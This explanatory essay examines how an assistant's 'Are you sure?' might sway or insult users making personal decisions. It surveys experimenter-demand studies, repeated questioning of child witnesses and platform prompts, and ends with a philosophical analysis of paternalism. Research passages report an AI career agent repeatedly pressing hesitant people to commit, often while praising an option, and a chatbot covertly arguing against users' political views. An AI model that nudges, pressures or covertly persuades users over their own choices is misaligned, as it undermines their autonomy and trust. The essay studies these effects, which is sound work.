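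The framing effect from the first section works mainly through attention. A user who is resigning may be thinking about the notice period and whom to tell first, and no longer about staying. "Are you sure?" reminds them that they could stay and makes staying look cautious, because "yes" leads to a big and possibly risky change, while "no" seems to leave them free to resign next week. Staying looks cautious even if the new employer will withdraw its offer on Friday.

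Asking users whether they are sure can also count against a good plan, because it sets a higher standard. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that they would be happier in the new job, and that the possible gain and loss are about equal. They have good reason to go, but their honest answer to "Are you sure?" would be "not completely," which may make them feel that they ought to wait. Leaving only has to be better than staying, though, and the AI hasn't asked whether they are sure about staying.

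This account predicts that people who announce a change will reverse their decision more often than people who announce that they are keeping things the same. If a user says they have turned down an offer, "Are you sure?" brings the offer back to mind, but few people would see accepting it as the cautious choice. The question can have this effect without implying disapproval, although the research on information leakage suggests that some users will also take the framing itself as a hint.

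### Where the idea of demand effects comes from

Psychologists began to worry about demand effects because of what people were willing to do in experiments. The classic account, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), describes two groups who were told to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had been asked for a favour typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked "Where?"

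Orne then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. One task was to add pairs of random digits, 224 sums to a sheet, with a stack of about 2,000 sheets to work through. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. In another version, each person had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and people still carried on for hours. Afterwards they said it must have been a test of endurance. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate how obliging participants can be but don't measure it.

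Orne concluded that participants want to be "good subjects." They try to work out what an experiment is meant to show and then help to show it, often without realising. He called the cues that give the purpose away demand characteristics. If a researcher gives the same test twice with something in between, for example, almost anyone can tell that the researcher expects a change. A confirmation question works in much the same way, because it repeats a question the person has already answered.

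Orne also suspected that the strongest cues convey the experimenter's purpose without making it obvious. When people become fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for, they may overcorrect in trying to be honest. If users react to assistants the same way, "Are you sure?" could change more answers than "I think you should stay," because users may resist an openly stated opinion.

### Measuring demand by exaggerating it

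Researchers can't easily run an experiment that gives no cues at all. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, therefore exaggerated the cues on purpose. In their model, a participant picks the action *a* that makes the following as large as possible:

*v*(*a*) + *a* × φ × E[*h*]

Here *v*(*a*) is what the participant gets from the action itself, such as the money they keep. E[*h*] is their belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certain it's a low *a*) to +1 (certain it's a high one), and φ is how much they want to please the researcher. If either φ or E[*h*] is zero, there is no demand effect. Likewise, a user who can't tell which answer an assistant wants, or doesn't care, will not change their answer to please it.

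The researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw the instructions to give, invest or work more than normal, and told others that they expected less. If these open statements are at least as informative as the hints in an ordinary experiment, people's behaviour without any hints lies between that of the two groups. In a stronger version, the researchers told one group "You will do us a favor" if you do more, and told the other group the same about doing less. About 19,000 people took part in the seven online experiments, which covered eleven standard tasks.

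When researchers told participants that they expected them to do more or less of something, the "more" and "less" groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in many tasks the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers asked for more or less as a favour, the average difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. In one task, participants decided how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Those told that the researchers expected less gave 17% less than those told that the researchers expected more. With the favour wording, the gap was 42%.

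The two wordings changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted about equally, so guessing the purpose was not enough to produce a large effect. The favour wording may have had a larger effect because it left people more certain of the purpose, which the researchers' either-or question couldn't detect. "Are you sure?" neither states an expectation nor asks for a favour, so this evidence suggests that a pure demand effect from it should be small.

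In another experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had people do the same task twice, the second time with the favour wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way. Women responded more to the wording than men did. In a ten-minute key-pressing task, the wording had about 3.5 times as much effect on people whose pay didn't depend on their score as on people who earned a cent per hundred points. Someone deciding whether to give up a salary has far more at stake, which is a reason to expect less compliance. However, in other tasks it made no clear difference whether the choices were hypothetical or for small amounts of real money.

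Political scientists found even less of an effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news items from different outlets. Some learned that the researchers expected them to prefer an outlet that favoured their own party, and in one version others learned the opposite. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share of people who could later identify it by 10 to 22 percentage points but didn't make the results fit the hypothesis any better.

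Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, this strengthened one result by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. In samples from a survey company, the bonus had no detectable effect. They compared the size of each experiment's effect with and without the information, so they would not have detected a hint that shifted everyone's answers equally. The 2018 economics experiments compared the answers themselves, which is closer to what happens when a user reverses a decision.

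Later work mostly agrees that the average effect is small. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, learning the hypothesis changed people's beliefs about the study but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average increase of about 0.21 standard deviations in answers that fit the hypothesis. But the estimated range for a new study runs from a decrease of 0.46 to an increase of 0.89, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any one study.

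### Why an assistant may differ from a survey

Mummolo and Peterson explain why demand effects should be weak in online surveys, but most of their reasons don't apply to a conversation. A survey respondent sees only one version of an experiment and has to work out the rest of the design to know which answer would help the researcher. A user who has just announced a resignation has less to work out, because the question is about their own plan and offers one obvious alternative. Surveys are also impersonal, whereas in laboratories the strongest cues came from dealing directly with the researcher.

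Many survey respondents also don't pay attention, and large numbers of them couldn't identify a hypothesis minutes after reading it. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), objected that inattention alone might explain the lack of demand effects. People who type out their own decision to an AI, by contrast, are likely to read its reply.

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from a trial of a four-day programme in which young adults reflected on their careers, some by talking to a GPT-4o agent and others by answering nearly the same questions on a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when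 people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubt.

Nepal and colleagues suggest that a person can skip a question on a form without consequence, while refusing to answer an agent that is visibly waiting feels like refusing a person. This is plausible, but people who already had doubts probably hesitated more, so the agent pressed them more. The agent was also asking people to make a decision, whereas "Are you sure?" asks someone to reopen one. Still, the suggestion is a reason for caution about assistants that repeat the question after a "yes."

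Other comparisons gave mixed results. In the experiment with the unreliable assistants, a full conversation moved people's confidence toward the assistant's answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 20 for a static hint. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a real £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They thought the chatbot was more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice. But the advisers almost never challenged anyone outright, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a direct challenge.

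### An experiment that would separate the routes

Researchers could find out which routes matter by recruiting people who have just told an assistant about a decision and randomly giving each person one of five replies. The reversal rates here are invented.

| Reply | What the user sees | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No question | The assistant simply helps | 3% |
| Random question | "Are you sure?" and a note that the question appears at random | 5% |
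| Unexplained question | "Are you sure?" and nothing else | 9% |
| Question from doubt | "Are you sure?" and a note that it appears when the assistant has doubts | 14% |
| Open opinion | "I think this is a mistake. Are you sure?" | 18% |

The 3% of users who reverse their choice without being asked would have changed their minds anyway. Asking a random question adds 2 percentage points. A random question reveals nothing about the user's plan, so this increase should come from attention, effort and framing. Leaving out the explanation adds another 4 points, which measure the effect of what users read into the question, whether through information, approval-seeking or demand.

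Telling users that the assistant has doubts raises the rate by a further 5 points, to 14%, which is 9 points above the 5% for a random question. The unexplained question produces 4 of those 9 points, as if users thought there was slightly less than an even chance that the assistant had doubts. The rate for the unexplained question would have been 14% if users treated every "Are you sure?" as a sign of doubt, and 5% if they read nothing into it.

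Stating the opinion openly adds the last 4 percentage points, which are the effect of stated disapproval beyond that of a vague doubt. The version with the open opinion has to keep the words "Are you sure?", because otherwise the comparison would also remove the pause and the framing. If Orne was right about obvious cues, the rate for this version might be below 14%.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), an earlier study, used something like the random question. Students made hypothetical choices about retirement savings and were later invited to reconsider some of them. The researchers worried that students would take the question itself as a sign that they should change, so about half of the invitations concerned pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students who came to both sessions revised 1.9% of the consistent pairs and 46.0% of the inconsistent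 ones. But they could see that the consistent choices agreed with each other, which is more reassurance than an "Are you sure?" gives.

The experiment would need many people because the differences are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 9%, researchers would need about 630 people in each group. For the gap between 3% and 5%, they would need about 1,500 in each group, or 7,500 across all five groups.

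The five replies don't separate the effects of information, approval-seeking and demand. To separate them, the researchers could let half of each group make their final choice on a page that the assistant can't see. Suppose the unexplained question then produces only 7%, while the random question still produces 5%. Half of the original 4-point difference would have come from approval-seeking or demand, and the other half would probably have come from information. As a check, the researchers could tell some users that the assistant has read their employment contract, which should strengthen only the effect of information.

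Approval-seeking and demand are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the user is trying to satisfy the asker. Researchers could tell some people that the assistant will keep no record of the conversation. Those people would have no reason to worry about its opinion of them later, though they might still do what the question seems to suggest. The researchers should also contact everyone three months later to see who actually resigned. They should separately count people who left the conversation without replying, since some may have dropped the matter only to avoid the effort.

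Participants would know they were in a study, so they might also try to please the researchers. The note about the assistant's doubts could look like an instruction to reconsider. To test for this, the researchers could use the method from the 2018 experiments and tell some people that they expect most participants to keep their decision, and others that they expect most to change it. If the unexplained question leads 8% of one group and 10% of the other to change their decision, the researchers' influence is small.

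Asking people afterwards why they changed their minds would help less. Orne described a "pact of ignorance," in which participants don't admit to having guessed the purpose of a study and researchers don't press them, because neither wants to throw away the data. Some people may also not believe a written note that the question is random. The researchers could let them roll a die on the screen and see that the question appears only on a six.

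## What experiments and field trials have measured

A direct test would take adults who had just announced a decision of their own, have an AI ask a random half of them "Are you sure?" and later check what they all did. Researchers have mostly tested parts of that situation, and none of the four closest bodies of evidence isolates the effect of an AI asking only "Are you sure?"

| Evidence | Who answered | What the question concerned | Who or what asked | Comparison |
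|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with child witnesses | Mostly children aged 4 to 11 | Something they had seen or suffered | An adult | The same child's first answer |
| Reconsidered choices | University students | Imaginary retirement investments | A survey screen | Choices that already agreed |
| Prompts on Tinder and Twitter | Ordinary users | A message that might offend someone | Software that had flagged the message | On Twitter, users who got no prompt |
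| Career conversations | Young adults in the US | Their own career plans | An AI agent | People who answered on a form |

### Witnesses who hear the question again

Psychologists have studied repeated questions for decades because courts need to know whether to believe a child who changes an answer. In *The effect of repeated questioning on children's accuracy and consistency*, Krähenbühl, Blades and Eiser (2009) staged an event for 156 children aged four to nine and interviewed each of them a week later. They asked eight open-ended questions and asked each one four more times in different words. The children changed over a quarter of their answers, usually to less accurate ones.

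Most of the harm came the first time a question was repeated. Further repeats made little difference if children had seen the answer during the event, but if they hadn't, and the right reply was "don't know," they became more likely to make something up the more often they heard the question.

For *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), Krähenbühl and Blades asked 136 children 20 questions about a live presentation, three times each. The children kept the same answer to only three-quarters of the questions. Those who changed an answer most often did so the second time they were asked, then kept the new one. Some questions asked for an opinion, which is closer to a decision than a memory is, but the overall figure combines these with questions of fact. In their 2009 paper, *Does the Form of Question Repetition Have an Effect on Children's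 Recall*, a third of the answers to repeated questions changed.

Adults seem to change their answers less often. In 1991 Debra Poole and Lawrence White had a man grab a pen in a brief staged scene, then questioned children aged four, six and eight, and adults, repeating each question within the interview. Four-year-olds changed their yes-or-no answers 8% to 16% of the time when a question was repeated, compared with 1% to 2% for six-year-olds and everyone older. Two years later, the researchers interviewed many of the same people again. The youngest were then six, and repeating questions within an interview did not affect any age group more than another.

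Even young children may not change an answer just because they hear the question twice. In a classic test by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an experimenter shows a child two equal rows of counters, asks whether they have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. About half of six-year-olds change their answer. Irene Neilson and colleagues found in 1983 that only 6% did so when the experimenter repeated the question without touching the counters. In a 1974 experiment by James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson, a "naughty" teddy bear, rather than the experimenter, disturbed the row, and the children were no longer swayed by the second question. Children in the standard test had apparently taken the adult's action as a sign that the adult wanted a new answer.

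Real police interviews differ from staged ones. In *What happens when interviewers ask repeated questions in forensic interviews with children*, La Rooy and Lamb studied transcripts of 37 interviews that British police officers and social workers held between 1994 and 1997 with children who alleged sexual abuse. Interviewers asked an average of about 147 questions per interview on the substance of the allegation, and used about eight of those questions to take the child back to an earlier answer.

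La Rooy and Lamb classed 62% of these repeats as challenges, meaning that the interviewer queried the truth of the answer. One of their examples is "Are you sure about that?" Yet children contradicted themselves after only 7% of all repeats. Working back from the averages per interview gives the approximate counts:

| Why the interviewer asked again | Repeats | Contradictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
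| To challenge the answer | 188 | 8 | 4% |
| For no apparent reason | 60 | 11 | 18% |
| For another reason, such as the child not hearing | 56 | 3 | 5% |
| All repeats | 304 | 22 | 7% |

Children changed their answers less often when the interviewer openly questioned the answer than when the interviewer just asked again. This is possibly because a child who hears "Really, is that what he was wearing?" knows what is in doubt and can say yes, while a child who hears the same question twice has to work out what was wrong with the first reply. But the second rate is based on 11 contradictions, perhaps from only a few children, and interviewers may have challenged the kinds of answers children were surest of.

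La Rooy and Lamb suggest that the children kept to their answers because they were describing serious events that they remembered well. Laboratory studies give this some support, since children who have seen a slideshow twice are harder to mislead about it than children who have seen it once. The same might hold for decisions. People asked "Are you sure?" might be less likely to drop a plan they have had for a year than one they made that morning. The interviews did not test this, and a child who repeats an answer may still have come to doubt it.

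How often people change an answer also depends on what counts as a change. Krähenbühl (2008), in *The effect of question repetition on young children's eyewitness testimony*, analysed 95 police interviews and found changes in 75% of children's responses to repeated questions, counting both new responses (55%) and additions to the original (20%). La Rooy and Lamb counted additions separately and reserved "contradiction" for answers that negated the first. A user who has decided to resign might answer "Are you sure?" with "yes, but after the bonus arrives," which adds to the decision, or "no, I'm staying," which reverses it. A company that counted both as changed minds would report a higher figure than one that counted only the second.

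These studies bear only indirectly on adults' decisions, because choosing to leave a job, for example, isn't a matter of remembering correctly. A witness can be wrong about what happened, and an adult who asks again may well know better.

### Students who saw their own contradictions

Economists have come closer to studying decisions by showing people that two of their choices conflict. In the experiment cited in the last section, Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to invest for an imaginary retirement. At 35 they could pick a safe investment or a riskier one, and at 50 they might have to choose again. The students saw how much each option would let them spend every year from the age of 65.

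The researchers presented the same choices in seven ways. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, and another combined the stages into a single set of odds. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1% had initially made different choices in these two versions.

Later, students saw two of their conflicting choices side by side and were asked whether the situations differed enough to justify choosing differently. Those who thought the choices should match could pick either option for both, or change their minds and leave everything as it was. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, the rate of conflicting choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the cases where they were possible.

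In simple choices between a safe and a risky option, the share of students choosing the risky one rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each round of reconsideration. Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the students' average taste for risk stayed the same and that they made fewer slips. Most of them preferred the risky options to begin with, so fewer slips meant more risky choices. This doesn't refute the earlier prediction that "Are you sure?" makes the cautious option look better. The students saw both of their choices, and the experiment cast no more doubt on one than the other, whereas "Are you sure you want to resign?" casts doubt only on resigning.

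Benjamin and colleagues accept that any attempt to show people their inconsistencies can make them feel they ought to remove them. They tried to limit this in several ways:

- They always offered the options of keeping both choices or switching both, so that the screen did not point to a single correction.
- They broke the principles of rational choice into steps simple enough for students to judge for themselves, without the researchers having to argue for them.
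- They mixed in choices that already agreed, which, as the last section described, students hardly ever changed.
- They asked students why they had revised or kept a choice, and one possible answer was that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Students gave that last answer for 1% of the inconsistencies they revised and 3% of those they left alone. Compliance would have produced the opposite pattern. But people who comply without noticing wouldn't tick the box, and people who notice may not admit it.

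The comparison between the two sessions is better evidence. Students who were working out what they preferred should arrive at similar answers both times, while those who only wanted to make their choices match within a session might pick the safe option in one session and the risky one in the next. The share of choices that agreed across the sessions rose from 68.1% before reconsideration to 72.2% after it, so the students had probably moved only a little closer to stable preferences.

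When participants revised their choices, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. People who gave the second reason may have learned something about themselves, or the questions may have created a preference that wasn't there before. An "Are you sure?" about a resignation could do either, and the person might not be able to tell which had happened.

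Other researchers have tried to reduce the pressure by letting participants set the standard. In an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, which Benjamin and colleagues review, people first selected general rules for their choices to follow. When a choice broke one of these rules, they changed the choice 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. An assistant could similarly remind a user who wants to resign that they said last week that keeping their health insurance mattered most to them.

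There is less evidence on real decisions. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study in which interviewers helped older Americans find their cheapest Medicare drug plan. Few wanted to switch, either because someone else had chosen their plan or because they were satisfied enough and feared the new one would be worse. In the Massachusetts organ donor experiment, by contrast, many unregistered participants signed up. Together, the two studies suggest that people who reconsider don't reliably become more cautious or more willing to change. Signing up as a donor took a moment and cost nothing, though, unlike leaving a job.

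### Prompts on Tinder and Twitter

A dating app and a social network have run the largest tests of an automatic "Are you sure?" In 2021, Tinder introduced a prompt that asks the question when a message may be offensive and warns the sender that the match may find the language disrespectful. Tinder said that early testing had cut inappropriate language in messages by more than 10%, and that people who had seen the prompt were less likely to be reported for inappropriate messages over the following month.

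These are the company's own figures, and the second is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because someone who has just sent an unusually nasty message will probably behave better the next month even without a prompt. Tinder moved the feature to language models in 2026, so the early result describes an older system.

Twitter's evidence is stronger because its researchers ran a randomised experiment. Its prompt asked "Want to review this before Tweeting?", explained that the company was asking people to review replies with potentially harmful or offensive language, and let the user send, edit or delete the reply. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022), users who could get the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who couldn't. Part of the difference came from tweets that people revised or deleted, but they also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterwards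 and received fewer offensive replies.

Twitter had also announced in 2021 that 34% of the people it prompted edited their reply or decided not to send it. A company can calculate this kind of reversal rate from its own logs. It measures something different from the 6% figure, though it sounds far more impressive, since an edited reply can still be offensive and many offensive tweets never trigger a prompt. The 34% also includes people who would have fixed a typo or reconsidered the reply without the prompt.

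The experiment can't show why the prompt worked. The effect lasted, which is some evidence against a pure demand effect, since that might fade once the prompt was gone. Some users may have learned that other people would find their words offensive. Others may have learned which words triggered the software and spelled them differently next time. The extra tap may have stopped a few who didn't care much about the reply.

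Both prompts differ from an assistant's question about a resignation in three ways. The message could hurt someone else, and most people accept that a platform may discourage that. The sender probably knew the rule already, so the prompt reminded them of something they may themselves believe when calmer. Both companies also explained why the prompt appeared. A user who gets a bare "Are you sure?" about leaving their job doesn't know why the assistant asked, and there is no agreed rule against resigning.

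The results could therefore overstate or understate the effect on personal decisions. They could overstate it because people lose almost nothing by giving up an insult, and because they have less reason to respect a company's opinion about their career than its opinion about abuse. They could understate it because someone angry at a stranger may care less about an app's message than a user cares about the view of an assistant that has just heard their life story.

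### An AI that pressed people to decide

In the career-reflection trial from the last section, 185 adults talked with a real AI about their own plans. Nepal and colleagues coded 17,930 conversation turns from the trial's two studies. Two people coded a sample by hand, and language models that matched them well enough labeled the rest.

One of their categories was requests to settle on a single goal, obstacle, strategy or step, which the agent made about ten times per person in the larger study. In 45% of these requests it also gave praise or approval, for example by calling an option a solid plan while asking the person to choose it. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent's decision points "were rarely neutral." But their broad definition of praise includes openers such as "Great," so some of these requests did not seriously favor an option.

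When people answered a request, they avoided a decision 15.3% of the time, for instance by combining the options or saying they didn't know. The agent then almost always asked again. In one typical exchange, it asked whether reaching out for advice or applying widely would work better. The participant wanted to combine the two. The agent approved, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed reaching out, maybe next week.

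Just over half of these second requests (55%) produced a commitment. On a scale of certainty from 1 to 5, judged from the wording, these commitments averaged 3.82, about half a point below the average for all other commitments. One in nine of the exchanges ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. The participant in the example may have inferred, like the children in the eyewitness experiments, that the first answer was not good enough.

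People who received more requests to decide ended the larger study with more doubt about their career plans. After adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt, each additional standard deviation in the number of requests was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt at the end (standardised β = .25). The estimate was similar when the researchers also adjusted for time spent and messages written, but it fell to .13 when they left out the planning day, which had the most requests.

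Of 32 tests of overall behaviour and later outcomes, this was the only one that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The adjusted p-value was below .001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bigger problem, as in the last section, is that hesitant people received more requests. The researchers controlled for doubt at the start, but someone could have begun to doubt during the week for unrelated reasons and hesitated more as a result.

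The smaller first study did not confirm the link (estimate .10, p = .40). Its agent made fewer than half as many requests per person, and it had only 51 participants, too few to distinguish no effect from an effect like the one in the larger study. The number of requests also did not predict anything a month later. Nepal and colleagues had predicted, before looking at the data, that people who received more requests would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but neither prediction held.

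People sounded more certain at the end of a session than at the start, and they worded the decisions the agent had requested about as firmly as the ones they volunteered. The added doubt appeared only in the survey afterwards, so researchers who judged the agent from its transcripts alone would have concluded that it helped people make up their minds. The last section raised the worry that a user might back down in conversation and resign anyway. These participants did roughly the opposite, committing to a plan in the conversation and doubting it later.

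The agent's instructions for the larger study told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it raised a doubt or counterpoint in only 1.2% of its turns, and over half of the participants never heard one. Open disagreement from the AI was therefore probably not what made some people less sure. Perhaps repeated requests can unsettle people even when the asker sounds encouraging. But "Are you sure?" reopens a settled question, unlike a request to choose between two next steps, which helps settle one. No version of the trial had the agent ask someone to reaffirm a choice they had already made.

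### Questions about confidence

Researchers have also tried to make people's confidence more accurate by asking them how sure they are. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had people predict incomes, a task with right answers, and measured how well their confidence matched their results. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

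The researchers sorted predictions into groups by confidence and used a standard measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose someone makes 100 predictions. They feel 90% sure of 60 of them but get only 70% of those right, and they feel 60% sure of the other 40 and get 60% right. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. They are overconfident about the predictions they feel surest of and well calibrated on the rest.

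Ma and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the error: having people consider how they might be wrong, having them think of the prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering how they might be wrong and getting feedback both helped, but people found the first more demanding and liked it less. In a further experiment with AI advice, people whose confidence the researchers had calibrated did better overall and were less likely to reject good advice, but they were just as likely as before to accept bad advice.

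The method is hard to apply to a decision like resigning from a job. To calibrate someone, a researcher needs many predictions and a correct answer for each, but a person who resigns makes one decision and has no correct answer to check it against. They could turn part of it into a prediction, such as "I'm 80% sure that I'll still be glad in a year," and check later, but a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether 80% was the right figure. The experiment is a reason to think that questions about confidence can help people judge facts, but it leaves open whether they help people make choices about their own lives.

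Questions do not always improve people's judgments, even on factual matters. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes. After an initial answer, everyone saw an AI's suggestion and then one of six kinds of further support. For 18 people, this support was AI-generated questions that prompted them to reflect on the suggestion. Their accuracy did not improve significantly (p = .302), and the researchers suspect that the questions demanded too much effort. With only 18 people, however, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

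The AI's bare suggestions had a much clearer effect on participants. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time. Someone who gives up a correct answer because an AI states a different one might also waver when an AI only asks "Are you sure?", but the question doesn't give them a specific answer to switch to.

### Conformity and open persuasion

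People also go along with an AI on moral questions, which have no agreed answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave answers they could see were wrong because everyone else in the room had. The 165 participants, in Russia, judged 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some were on a video call with actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard a supposed AI give its answer, with or without a short justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people would say.

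On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the two AI versions was large and statistically significant. So much of the AI's influence came from its reasons, and a sentence about minimising harm influenced people nearly as much as a group of people did. If the same is true of personal decisions, a bare "Are you sure?" should have less effect than "Are you sure? Most people who leave without savings regret it," because the bare question gives the user no argument to adopt.

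The study has limits beyond its use of imaginary dilemmas. The AI was a set of recordings that an assistant played, and it only stated answers and never asked questions. Participants heard its answer before giving their own, so the experiment measured whether they followed a view, not whether they abandoned one they had already announced. People tend to defend public commitments, so someone who has announced a resignation may be harder to sway. Participants also spoke their answers aloud to a system that seemed able to hear them, so some may have conformed without agreeing.

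*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) helps show how much an unstated opinion can influence people. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinion had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

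People's views shifted far more when the chatbot made its case openly, which is evidence against applying Orne's suspicion about subtle cues too readily to AI. But an open case contains arguments, and "I think you should stay" on its own might shift views by much less than 21 points. The subject also differs. People may hold a view on economic policy loosely because little in their life depends on it, whereas the user who is resigning has a salary at stake and knows more about the job than the chatbot does.

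A user who gets "Are you sure?" is like the covert group in that the assistant never says what it thinks. But the covert arguments came up in conversations about other things, while the question interrupts a decision the user has just announced and requires an answer. The 1-point result therefore probably understates the effect a well-timed question could have, and neither figure is a good estimate of how many people would stay in their jobs.

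## Whether implied disapproval wrongs the user

Suppose a user says they are resigning, the assistant asks "Are you sure?", and the user answers "yes" and resigns as planned. The question didn't change the decision, so it would not show up in a count of reversed decisions, but the user may still feel that the assistant should not have asked.

People who feel this way often call the question paternalistic. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with people for their own good, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. The two usual answers are that it coerces people and that it comes from a bad intention. Neither would give the user much of a complaint, since anyone can get past "Are you sure?" with one word and the model may not intend anything. Nicolas Cornell rejects both answers in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015). He proposes an expressive theory, which holds that paternalism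 is wrong because it expresses the view that the actor knows better than the person acted upon, which is usually an insult.

### How a question could be an insult

Cornell argues that force and offence don't always go together. In one of his examples, retold by his critic Jonathan Turner in *On the expressive theory of paternalism* (2023), a husband secretly has his overworked wife's meetings moved and takes her sailing. He has overridden her plans, but in a respectful marriage this may be harmless. A husband who never forces anything on his wife, but constantly treats her as unable to choose well, does her a greater wrong.

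On Cornell's definition, an act is paternalistic if it benefits another person and implies that the actor knows better than that person what is good for them. Shouting "I know better than you" at someone isn't paternalism, because it doesn't look like help. Cornell also counts acts which imply that someone knows what is good for them but lacks the willpower to do it. Whether a paternalistic act is wrong depends on how insulting it is in the circumstances.

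Other philosophers had already connected paternalism with insult. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalists take over a matter that belongs to someone else because they think their own judgment is superior, and that this insults competent people. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objected to the judgment behind paternalism that a person can't form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Both focus on the paternalist's motive, but Cornell thinks people can be paternalistic by accident, just as they can insult someone by accident. For example, a father might buy his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, when she has no wish to work in an office.

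If motive doesn't settle what an act expresses, Cornell says it often depends on which justifications for the act are available. A man whose friend Sally hasn't called back thinks she isn't interested in him, until he learns that she was having her wisdom teeth out. Her silence then no longer expresses a lack of interest. Someone asked "Are you sure?" looks for a justification in much the same way, and the question is insulting if the only plausible one is that the asker doubts their judgment.

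### A resignation, a tattoo and a breakup

For "Are you sure?" to wrong a user on Cornell's theory, four things have to be true:

1. The question looks like an attempt to help the user.
2. It expresses that the asker knows better than the user what is good for them.
3. The decision belongs to the user.
4. Expressing this is insulting in the circumstances.

An assistant's question usually meets the first condition, because a chance to reconsider looks like help. A phone company's question before it cancels a contract is an exception, because customers who resent the question will see it as a sales tactic.

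The third condition holds for all three decisions. People decide what goes on their own skin. A resignation may affect a family that depends on the salary, and a breakup will hurt the partner, but neither effect gives anyone else the right to decide. Cornell quotes the philosopher Peter de Marneffe's observation that some liberties, such as the freedom to marry, symbolise adulthood, while the freedom to drive without a seat belt does not. The freedom to leave a partner seems to symbolise adulthood too, so people may take more offence at a question about a breakup than at one about a pension.

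The second condition is the most doubtful, because a first "Are you sure?" suggests only some unspecified hesitation. An assistant that suspects a resigning user has forgotten a bonus is claiming to know a fact, which is a much smaller claim than knowing what is good for the user. Users can easily think of facts like this that would explain the question, so an inoffensive justification is available.

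"Are you sure?" has fewer inoffensive explanations when the user is deciding on a tattoo than when they are deciding on a salary. Every adult knows that tattoos are permanent, so the question seems to suggest that the user hasn't thought about the obvious or has bad taste. With a breakup, the assistant has only the user's account of the partner, and it is hard to see what it could know better than the user. If the user has described a partner who frightens them, the question suggests that they have misjudged their own danger, which is worse than an insult about taste. The size of a decision is therefore a poor guide to how insulting the question is, and asking it about a tattoo can be more offensive than asking it about a salary.

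On the fourth condition, Cornell notes that people often misjudge their own interests, and he thinks it is a bit arrogant to treat every doubt as an insult. He would accept his wife making him eat vegetables now and then, but not a stranger in the street telling him to give up pleated trousers. On his account, paternalism becomes objectionable when it implies "wholesale superiority" rather than a better view of one matter. By that standard, asking a user once whether they are sure about resigning is a small discourtesy at most. Questioning the same user again about a tattoo and then a holiday would be more objectionable.

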